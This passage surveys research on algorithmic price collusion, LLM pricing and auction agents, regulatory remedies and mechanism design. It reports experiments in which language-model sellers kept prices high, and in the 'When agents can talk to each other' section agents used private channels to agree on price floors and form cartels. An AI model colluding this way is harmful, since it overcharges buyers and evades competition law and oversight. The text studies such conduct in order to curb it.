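The theorem describes long-run behaviour, which can take a very long time to reach. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, including each with a copy of itself, and ran each pair for ten million rounds. Competition in their market is harsher than in the logit market because the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every buyer, so the competitive price is close to cost.

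Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended up competitive, compared with only 5 of the 7 pairings with it. UCB picks the action with the best average payoff so far, after adding a bonus for actions it has tried less often. When it played a copy of itself, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that offers one possible reason. If two identical algorithms do not randomise, they make the same price changes at the same time, so neither ever learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. This would be spurious collusion, and another case in which copies suffer or benefit from making the same choice.

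How long it took to reach the competitive price depended on what the sellers could learn from each round.

| Sellers that could work out what every other price would have earned | Typical time to reach competitive prices |
|---|---|
| **Both** | Within 10,000 rounds |
| **One** | About 50,000 rounds |
| **Neither** | About 600,000 rounds, and up to several million |

At one price change a minute, 600,000 rounds take about 14 months. The time scale that makes collusion between Q-learners look remote therefore also makes competition between many other learners look remote. Buyers could pay high prices for a long time while the algorithms are still learning. (Language-model sellers, the subject of the next section, adapt much faster.)

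The experiment also suggests that optimising long-run reward does not by itself lead to collusion. PPO, one of the seven algorithms, optimises long-run reward as Q-learning does, but it still ended up competitive in five of its seven pairings.

### How to exploit a learner

So far, both sides have been learning, but an agent may know that its opponent is a learner and plan accordingly. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calls such an agent an *optimiser* and compares its payoff with the *leader's value*. This is the most the optimiser could get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, if the other side then plays a best response.

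Under mild conditions, an optimiser can get at least roughly the leader's value against any low-regret learner by playing the leader's strategy in every round until the learner has adapted. It can sometimes do better against a mean-based learner. In the game below, adapted from Deng and colleagues, the first number is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
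|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's value is 0. The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the best total so far. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, and Middle's hypothetical total falls to −500. The optimiser then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. Left loses its small lead within about 50 rounds, which leaves Right with the best total, 0. Middle is now the best response, but it needs all 500 rounds of Bottom to catch up with Right. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each, or 0.9 a round overall.

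The learner's total payoff is about 0. No fixed action would have done better, so it has no regret. But its total would have been about 450 higher if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, which is a swap regret of 0.45 per round.

A learner with low swap regret cannot lose out in this way. Among the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average play, or swapping it for another would have raised the learner's payoff. These rounds are then like a game in which the optimiser commits to a strategy and the learner responds, so the optimiser cannot average much more than the leader's value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that an optimiser facing any algorithm without low swap regret can get substantially more than the leader's value in some game.

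No algorithm can therefore be both mean-based and low in swap regret, so a principal has to choose between the two. The choice can matter a great deal in trade, where a seller can extract almost all of the welfare from a mean-based buyer, according to a 2018 result cited in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026). Low swap regret is unnecessary in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, or where the learner has only two actions, because ordinary low regret already limits the optimiser to the leader's value there.

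### High prices without threats

An algorithm that protects a seller from exploitation does not thereby protect buyers. Suppose that, in the usual test case, one seller uses any low-regret algorithm and the other charges 1.64 in every round. The learner will learn to charge its best response, 1.55. The fixed-price seller then earns 0.237 and the learner earns 0.295, compared with 0.223 each under competition. Neither seller threatens the other, since one never changes its price and the other only adapts to that price.

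Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the effect is much stronger when the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Suppose costs are zero and buyers will pay up to 1, so the competitive price is close to 0. The stubborn seller draws a new price at random each round, with a 1/(e·p) chance that it is above p, for every p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. The learner then earns p × 1/(e·p) = 1/e on average at any price in this range, so a tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price near 1 its most profitable choice. The stubborn seller undercuts it most of the time and also earns 1/e on average. Buyers therefore pay 2/e on average, or about 74% of the monopoly price.

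If the learner has low swap regret, this pairing of a stubborn seller and a learner is even an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. The stubborn seller already gets the leader's value, which is the most it can get, and the learner is playing a best response to a rival that never changes its strategy. High prices therefore do not require threats or a failure to optimise, although many economists had assumed that they did. A ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would not prevent high prices.

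This also limits what follows from the theorem about domination-avoiding sellers. Two of them will compete, but either could earn more by replacing its algorithm with a rule that ignores its rival. In the test case, switching to a fixed price raises the seller's profit only from 0.223 to 0.237. In the winner-takes-all market, the rival would undercut a fixed price, but drawing a new price at random each round, as described above, raises the seller's profit from almost nothing to 0.37. A marketplace that relies on learning algorithms to keep prices low also has to consider whether sellers will want to use them.

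### Why users may mislead their own agents

A similar problem arises when people tell a learning agent what they want. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each report the value of an item to an agent, which then bids in a long series of auctions for such items. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, so it would seem that users should also be honest with their agents there.

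But the agents do not learn to bid truthfully. When they use multiplicative weights and the reported values are 1 and 0.5, the first agent soon wins every auction. The second agent then earns nothing from any bid up to its own value, so it has no reason to move its bids towards 0.5, and they remain spread out below that value. As a result, the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

When a user values the item at 0.4 and a rival reports 0.5, the user's agent always loses if the user is honest. Claiming a value of 1 makes the agent win every time at a price of about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13 per auction. The item then always goes to the person who values it less, and efficiency falls to 80%.

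In a first-price auction, where bidding one's true value is a mistake, the agent with the lower value bids up to about that value, and the other learns to bid just above it. The user with the higher value therefore wins and pays roughly the second-highest value. This is the outcome a second-price auction should have had, so users do best to tell their agents their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for mean-based agents whose bids settle into a stable pattern.

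In more complex auctions, strategic reporting can greatly reduce the auctioneer's revenue. When two users with equal values competed for two advertising positions in a first-price auction, the auctioneer received 31% of welfare if both reported honestly. When both chose their reports strategically, one exaggerated its value as much as possible, the other understated its value, and the auctioneer's share fell to 11%.

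A companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), shows that even an action that is strictly best in the original game may not be the best one to report to a learning agent. Designers therefore have to analyse the game between users as well as the game between their agents. They can sometimes restore users' incentive to report honestly by changing the agents' game. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) does this by constructing auctions with random outcomes in which each agent eventually bids the value its user reported, whatever the others do.

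## Do language-model sellers collude, and what prevents it?

Q-learners take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices, but sellers that run on language models do so in fewer than 300. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed this in the logit market from the last section, where two sellers with a unit cost of 1 each charge 1.47 if they compete and 1.92 if they maximise their joint profit.

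### Two prompts for the same seller

A separate GPT-4 agent set each seller's price. Each round, the agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with its own notes from the previous round. It was not given the demand function or told that its rival was an AI agent, and the two agents could not exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the agent to give top priority to the user's long-run profit. In the *profit prompt*, they also warned it not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the *undercutting prompt*, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and pointed out that a seller usually sells more if it charges less than its rival.

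With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the sellers captured 55% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt gave agents no new knowledge, since agents with the profit prompt, when asked, said that undercutting raises sales in 20 out of 20 trials. An instruction that few merchants would consider collusive can therefore change prices substantially.

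In a separate experiment, prompt wording also affected bids in a first-price auction between two agents that valued the item equally. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments each made a profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often each made 0.6%.

Later models also price above the competitive level, though less consistently. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the profit prompt charged 1.79 on average and captured 43% of the profit gap. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices averaged 1.73 with the profit prompt and 1.40 with the undercutting prompt, which is below the competitive price. The prompt's wording therefore affects prices in another developer's model too, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not replicate.

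### Fear of a price war

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Both versions erased the agent's other notes, so the difference must come from what the sentences said. Each effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so a single sentence of this kind explains only part of that gap.

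The agents retaliated against price cuts, but only weakly. With the profit prompt, a rival's cut of 0.10 led an agent to lower its own price by about 0.01 in the next round, and roughly half of any change carried over from one round to the next. The agent's cuts therefore add up to about 0.02. Starting from the monopoly price, a seller that charges 0.10 less for one round gains about 0.043, and a response of this size costs it about 0.010.

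Retaliation this mild should not deter a seller that correctly predicts it. By contrast, the Q-learners in the last section punished a forced price cut harshly enough to make it unprofitable in nearly all cases. GPT-4 agents may therefore keep prices high more because they predict a price war than because a cut would start one, which would make the collusion partly spurious. However, the estimate is an average over mostly small price changes, and a large cut could provoke stronger retaliation.

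If retaliation is weak, a seller that undercuts should do well. This happened when an agent with the profit prompt competed against one with the undercutting prompt. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutter charged less and earned more than its rival.

### When agents can talk to each other

Agents collude more easily when they can communicate. In an experiment by Anthropic, between three and eight agents with the same wholesale cost set prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on explicit price floors.

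Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but does not report the price levels. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer, not just Anthropic, used an optional private chat channel to form cartels and set price floors. The only goal in their prompts was to maximise profit.

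### Markets with several kinds of agent

Most of these experiments give every seller the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how a bias in a shared model can lead two sellers to collude, which suggests that a mix of models might be safer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four developers with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. The competitive price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows eight of the eleven combinations, with 20 runs of each.

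| Sellers | Average price | Share of the profit gap captured | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| **Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| **Four DeepSeek Flash** | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| **Four GPT-5 Nano** | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
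| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT-5 Nano sellers earned low profits because their prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers bought nothing, not because they competed. This left buyers slightly worse off than a cartel would have. The same model almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, so its behaviour in that game would have been a poor guide to how it behaved as a seller.

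Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Each model's opening price and when it stopped adjusting mattered more. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models rarely changed them. Prices therefore tended to settle at a higher level in markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek. Only the market with one seller from each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The evidence for the two-model markets is weaker, since none of their differences remains significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

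The sellers that profited most from high prices were those that slightly undercut their rivals. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned considerably more. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time. As in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, weak retaliation made slight undercutting profitable.

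*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The study used an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in the two-seller market, with ten runs per condition. Two patient agents, prompted with a discount factor of 0.95, settled on a price of 1.80. When one of them instead had a discount factor of 0, and so cared only about the current round, prices fell to 1.62. When both had a discount factor of 0, they charged the competitive price of 1.47.

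This seems to conflict with another test by Fish and colleagues, in which telling GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profit left the average price at 1.69. But that instruction was much vaguer because it didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit, whereas a discount factor of 0 makes future punishment irrelevant.

Prices also stayed fairly low when a patient language model faced a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner. Prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, and the lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it had not. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no difference, and the average price was 1.78. In a typical run, the larger model established the high price, then charged slightly less than the smaller one. A price leader can therefore profit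 if it also undercuts its rival, which Lee's Gemini sellers mostly failed to do.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fails with five sellers, whose prices they put at 3% above the competitive level. But they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison understates the markup in markets with more than two.

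| Patient sellers | Price | Competitive price for that number | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| **3** | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| **4** | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| **5** | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The five sellers' prices had not settled by the last round, so the figure given for them is the lowest price any of them charged in that round. Their average price rise was probably larger. Adding sellers beyond three weakens collusion, but some remained with five.

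How easily collusion breaks down also depends on the model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Making one of them impatient lowered the price to 2.00, still 36% above the competitive price.

### Same model, different deployment

A seller also decides what information its model receives and what kind of answer the model gives. Bichler and colleagues found that these choices can determine whether prices are high, even in a market where the seller with the lower price gets every buyer.

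In one deployment, modelled on the agents of Fish and colleagues, the language model reads the raw history of both sellers' prices and chooses one price each round. Two such agents kept prices high. In another deployment, the model receives a summary of how profitable its own past prices were, and every 25 rounds it assigns a probability to each possible price. Software then draws the agent's prices from that distribution. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

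Bichler and colleagues suggest that agents given a raw price history can easily notice and maintain a shared high price. An agent that works from summaries behaves more like a cautious search algorithm. It favours recently profitable prices, rarely tries higher ones, and lowers its price when a higher one fails. The two deployments differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most.

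Prices can stay high when only one seller sees its rival's prices. In one such pairing, that seller repeatedly set a high price, and the other learned to charge just below it. The first seller occasionally cut its price for a short time to win buyers, then returned to the high price. Both kept charging more than cost, but their prices never settled. A regulator who examined only the models and their prompts would miss the features of deployment that produce such patterns.

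### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agents, but studies disagree sharply about whether this works. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and the agents charged about 1.04, barely above cost. Garra instead warned agents that someone was monitoring the market. With the profit prompt, this warning reduced the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, which was still above the competitive price. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written constitution that prohibited collusion, but it had no reliable effect.

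The studies used different models, instructions and markets, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. GPT-5-mini's very low prices are not clearly a success either. In the test without the instruction, two impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, although each would have earned more in that round by charging more. The model seems to switch between extreme prices instead of working out a competitive one.

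Even if an instruction reliably prevented collusion, sellers who profit from high prices would have no reason to include it, and a regulator could not easily check what a private prompt contains.

### Requiring learners that cannot collude

A regulator could instead require sellers to use algorithms that provably end up competing, such as the domination-avoiding learners described in the last section. Bichler and colleagues cite a similar proof that two sellers with low swap regret end up within one price step of the competitive price when every buyer goes to the seller with the lower price.

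The main weakness of requiring sellers to use particular learning algorithms is that sellers have reasons to use something else. Standard learners that receive only their own profits as feedback explore for a long time. Language-model agents earned more than these learners by adapting faster and undercutting them during that phase. This advantage largely disappeared against learners that could calculate what every other price would have earned, so a regulator would do better to require that kind. But those learners need information about how demand responds to prices, which real sellers often lack. Someone would also have to inspect each seller's software and confirm that it matches the seller's description.

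### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), propose testing a seller's data instead of its software. The auditor uses the seller's record of prices and sales to estimate what other prices would have earned, then calculates a form of swap regret. A seller passes if its regret is low enough.

Suppose two sellers in the usual market both charge 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. Either could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66, so each has a regret of about 0.07 per round and fails the audit. At the competitive price, both have a regret of zero and pass. A strict enough audit would also detect the fixed-price seller of the last section, which earns 0.237 by always charging 1.64 but could have earned about 0.254 by charging 1.51. The auditor does not have to prove a threat, agreement or intention. Regulators cannot replace the audit by reading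 the agents' stated reasoning, which *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found is not enough on its own to detect collusion.

One weakness of the audit is that a seller can pass it by overstating its costs. A seller whose real unit cost is 1 can charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and pass if it convinces the auditor that its cost is 1.53, because 1.92 would then be its best response. In a follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge this problem and suggest that regulators limit claimed costs to a reasonable range for the seller's industry.

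The audit also needs data on prices other than a seller's usual one, and a seller that never changes its price produces none. This is a particular problem with language models. In Lee's markets, 33% of Gemini sellers and 41% of Claude sellers never changed their price after round 30. An auditor might have to require occasional price experiments, which would cost honest sellers some profit too.

### Sanctions that agents can anticipate

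Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested an enforcement system that runs alongside the market. Its rulebook, which they call a *governance graph*, is a public document that sets out the legal states a seller can be in, what evidence moves it from one state to another, which sanctions follow, and how it can return to good standing. One program turns market outcomes into cases, and another applies only the consequences that the document lists. The system keeps a permanent log and never changes a seller's decision directly.

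In this experiment, two sellers chose how much of several products to supply. They could collude by dividing the products between them so that each faced less competition. The researchers ran 90 markets under each set of rules. Some pairs of sellers used the same model, and others used models from different developers. Severe collusion developed in 50% of markets without enforcement and 5.6% with the governance graph. The average level of collusion on the researchers' scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

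Sanctions can work even when agents do not know about them. Garra reduced the profit that agents observed in each round to

profit − φ · X,

where φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average price, and X is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The agents learned nothing about this formula and saw only their reduced profits. With the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the competitive level. This result rests on seven runs with one model.

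The main weakness of such penalties is that someone must know what a competitive outcome looks like. Garra's formula uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which are easy to calculate in a simulation but which a real regulator would have to estimate. Sellers with high costs pay penalties for competing if the estimate is too low, and collusion goes unpunished if it is too high. When the rulebook is public, capable agents can also look for forms of collusion that it does not cover.

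### Limiting what agents see

Collusion depends on sellers noticing when a rival cuts its price. Let g be a seller's gain from undercutting for one round, l its loss in every later round of punishment, and ρ the probability that its rival detects the cut. Keppo and colleagues show that grim trigger sustains collusion only if both sellers' discount factors satisfy

**δ ≥ g / (g + ρ · l).**

In the usual market (g ≈ 0.074, l ≈ 0.115), the discount factor sellers need to sustain collusion rises from 0.39 to 0.76 if rivals notice only one price cut in five.

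Experiments confirm that hiding past prices from an agent lowers average prices, but not always by as much as expected. When Keppo and colleagues stopped one agent from seeing its rival's past prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. The agent that could still see past prices first tested whether its rival would match its price increases, then began to undercut it. With GPT-5-mini, the average fell only from 2.31 to 2.09, still above the monopoly price.

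This remedy is hard to apply because buyers need to see prices to compare them, and a seller's software can usually collect whatever buyers can see. Restricting the exchange of private data or removing private channels between agents is more practical, but neither would have stopped the GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues, which used only prices and their own results.

### Rewarding price cuts

A marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by showing cheaper sellers to more buyers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using theory and simulations with Q-learners.

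If the platform shows buyers only the cheaper of the two sellers, and alternates between them when their prices are equal, colluding sellers do best at a price of 1.80, where each earns 0.276 a round on average. A seller that charges slightly less gets every sale and earns 0.552. But the punishment is also harsher, because competition for the single place drives profits to almost zero. As a result, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises only from 0.39 to 0.5, so patient sellers can still collude.

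If the sellers collude despite the rule, the rule leaves buyers worse off. Buyers can no longer choose between two products, and their surplus (what their purchases are worth to them, minus what they pay) is 0.29 a round, compared with 0.33 at the monopoly price without the rule. If the rule drives prices down to cost, their surplus is 1.00, compared with 0.72 under ordinary competition.

Johnson and colleagues get better results from a rule based on past behaviour. A seller that cuts its price wins the prominent place and keeps an advantage in later rounds as long as its price stays low. Its rival then cannot easily punish it, so even very patient sellers have a reason to cut prices first. However, the platform must favour one seller over another that charges about the same, which sellers may consider unfair. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may also not want the lowest prices.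 The simulations used Q-learners, so they do not show how language models would respond, especially models that tend to stop adjusting their prices.

### What the law can reach

Some of these remedies would need new legislation, because antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, as Lee notes. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Neither provision prohibits a firm from watching its rivals and independently matching their prices.

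Two merchants whose GPT-4 agents never communicate could therefore charge close to the monopoly price, probably without breaking either rule. The merchants might not know this was happening. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether using it to help set prices would lead a merchant to collude, it answered no. Agents that agree on price floors over a private channel leave much better evidence, but a court would still have to decide whether their principals are responsible for the agreement.

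Authorities have signalled that they will not accept pricing software as an excuse for collusion. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee under the firm's direction, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

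In the leading American case, the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used private information from competing landlords to recommend rents. Under the proposed settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with hidden prices as support for this approach. The settlement does not cover agents that learn to keep prices high using only public prices.

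New York and California have gone further. Since December 2025, New York landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from several landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing others into adopting the prices that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

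California defines a shared pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more parties, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. This could include a language model that two competing shops both use to respond to each other's prices. But if each shop chose the model independently and did not pressure the other, a court would still need evidence of a conspiracy.

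## Can rules make honesty each agent's best choice?

An auditor checking a seller's prices needs to know the seller's costs, and the seller gains by overstating them. Those costs are *private information*, meaning that only one agent knows them but the right outcome depends on them. *Mechanism design*, a branch of economics that dates from Leonid Hurwicz's papers of 1960 to 1973, looks for rules that give agents no reason to lie about private information.

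### Asking for the truth

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. In a *direct* mechanism, each agent simply reports its private information, or *type*. Let F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) be the outcome, including payments, when agent i reports θᵢ and the others report θ₋ᵢ. Let uᵢ(x, θᵢ) be the worth of outcome x to agent i when its true type is θᵢ. In the definition used by Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, the mechanism is incentive-compatible in dominant strategies if

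uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for every agent, every true type θᵢ, every lie θ′ᵢ and every set of reports by the others. Such a mechanism is also called *strategy-proof*. A weaker form of incentive compatibility requires only that honesty is best on average, given what an agent believes about the others' types and provided that the others are honest.

The *revelation principle*, which economists developed between 1973 and 1979, shows that a designer can do no better with elaborate rules than by asking agents for the truth. Suppose two agents bid in a first-price auction, and each has a value for the item that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The designer could instead ask both agents for their values, halve the answers and treat the results as bids. Lying would then have the same effect as bidding something other than half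 one's value in the original auction, which would not benefit the agent. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same as in the original auction.

The same argument applies to any equilibrium of any mechanism, because the designer can build the agents' strategies into the rules. The designer can therefore find out what is achievable in equilibrium by studying only mechanisms in which agents report honestly. But the direct version may also have other, worse equilibria, and agents must trust the designer to use their reports as promised.

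### Why the winner pays the second-highest bid

Suppose a provider auctions a block of computing time. Agent A values it at 10 and agent B at 7. The higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid, a rule that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Let b be B's bid, which A does not know.

- If b is below 10, a bid of 10 wins and earns A a profit of 10 − b. Every other bid above b earns the same, and a bid below b earns nothing.
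- If b is above 10, a bid of 10 loses and earns nothing. A could win only by bidding more than b, and would then pay more than the block is worth to it.
- If b is exactly 10, A's profit is zero whether it wins or loses.

No bid does better than 10 in any of these cases, so bidding 10 is a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, and to any number of bidders if b stands for the highest rival bid. So A bids 10, B bids 7, and A wins and pays 7. A would not save anything by lowering its bid to 8, because its bid determines only whether it wins.

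### Paying for the harm to others

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism* extends this idea to any number of items. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays

(the highest total value the others could have had without it) − (the total value the others actually get).

Suppose the provider has two blocks. A now wants both or nothing, and values the pair at 12. B and C each want one block, which B values at 8 and C values at 7. Giving one block each to B and C creates the most value, 15.

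| | Receives | Others' best total without it | Others' actual total | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Nothing | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **B** | One block | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| **C** | One block | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy here because each agent's payoff equals its own value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount that its report cannot change. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, so an agent that reports its true value gets the outcome that maximises its own payoff. The marginal-cost tolls described earlier apply the same principle.

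The mechanism has weaknesses, though. The provider receives only 9, although A would have paid 12. B and C could also agree to claim a value of 12 each, and both would then pay nothing. (One agent that wanted both blocks could try the same trick under two names, which a later section covers.)

### Two things no rule can do

Payments give agents a reason to be honest in these auctions, but many groups have to decide without payments. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 separately studied rules that do not use chance, where at least three outcomes can win and agents may rank them in any order. They proved that the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one agent's favourite always wins.

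Suppose nine agents vote on which of three data formats to share. Four prefer X, three prefer Y, and two prefer Z but like Y better than X. If the format with the most votes wins and all vote honestly, X wins. Z's two supporters can get a result they prefer by voting for Y, which then wins by five votes to four. Voting for an option you like less can never help you when there are only two, but with three, an agent whose favourite cannot win may be able to decide between the other two by voting for one of them. Changing the voting rule makes this problem arise in different cases, and only a dictatorship removes it completely.

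Rules can make honesty each agent's best choice if the agents' preferences are restricted. Suppose agents must choose a number, and each wants it as close as possible to its own ideal. If the ideals are 2, 5 and 9 and the rule picks the median of the reported ideals, honest reports produce 5. The agent that wants 9 cannot raise the result by claiming 100, and claiming less than 5 would only lower it.

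Payments have limits too. In the earlier haggling example, the seller will accept as little as $60 and the buyer will pay up to $100. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, neither side's report can affect its own price. Under the VCG rule, the buyer would pay $60 and the seller would receive $100, so someone else would have to contribute the missing $40, which is the entire gain from the deal. Without that subsidy, at least one side can improve its price by misreporting, and some worthwhile deals fail as a result.

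Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen without paying a subsidy or forcing someone to trade at an expected loss. This is true even if honesty only has to be best on average.

The loss can be moderate. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best unsubsidised mechanism allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. That prevents 44% of worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so 84% of the possible gain remains. (A later section asks how much more a designer loses when it does not know how values are distributed.)

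### Do language models notice that honesty pays?

A dominant strategy helps only if agents recognise it, and people often do not. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this with mechanisms that match applicants to places without payments. The best known is *deferred acceptance*:

1. Each applicant applies to its first choice.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest.
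3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and companies may drop the applicant they are holding for a better one. This continues until there are no more rejections.

Applicant-proposing *deferred acceptance* produces a *stable* result if everyone reports honestly, meaning that no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the match they have. Honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants, because a rejection never hurts their chances with the next company. Under the *Boston mechanism*, every acceptance is final, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already taken.

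Each simulated market had five applicants and five companies, all running on either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran 100 trials of each setting. They told the agents everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The table compares the results with those of earlier experiments on people.

| Mechanism | Is honesty dominant? | Honest language models | Honest people |
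|---|---|---|---|
| **Deferred acceptance** | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance**, which gives up some stability to get applicants better places | No | 87% | About 70% |
| **Random serial dictatorship**, in which applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| **Top trading cycles**, in which applicants trade their priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

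The first two rows cover markets where a participant can gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule. These rows give the closest comparison between models and people, because both received the same instructions.

The models were more honest than people, but their behaviour did not always match the theory. Gemini lied more under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where it sometimes does. Its lies may have been reasoning errors, since both procedures are complicated. Under the Boston mechanism, agents lied often, and many gained by it. Agents were slightly less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described school or nursery admissions, although the rules were identical.

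Deferred acceptance improved results despite some dishonesty, producing a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, the figure never exceeded 60%. Free negotiation worked better when applicants chose whom to talk to, and in a few settings it nearly always led to a stable match.

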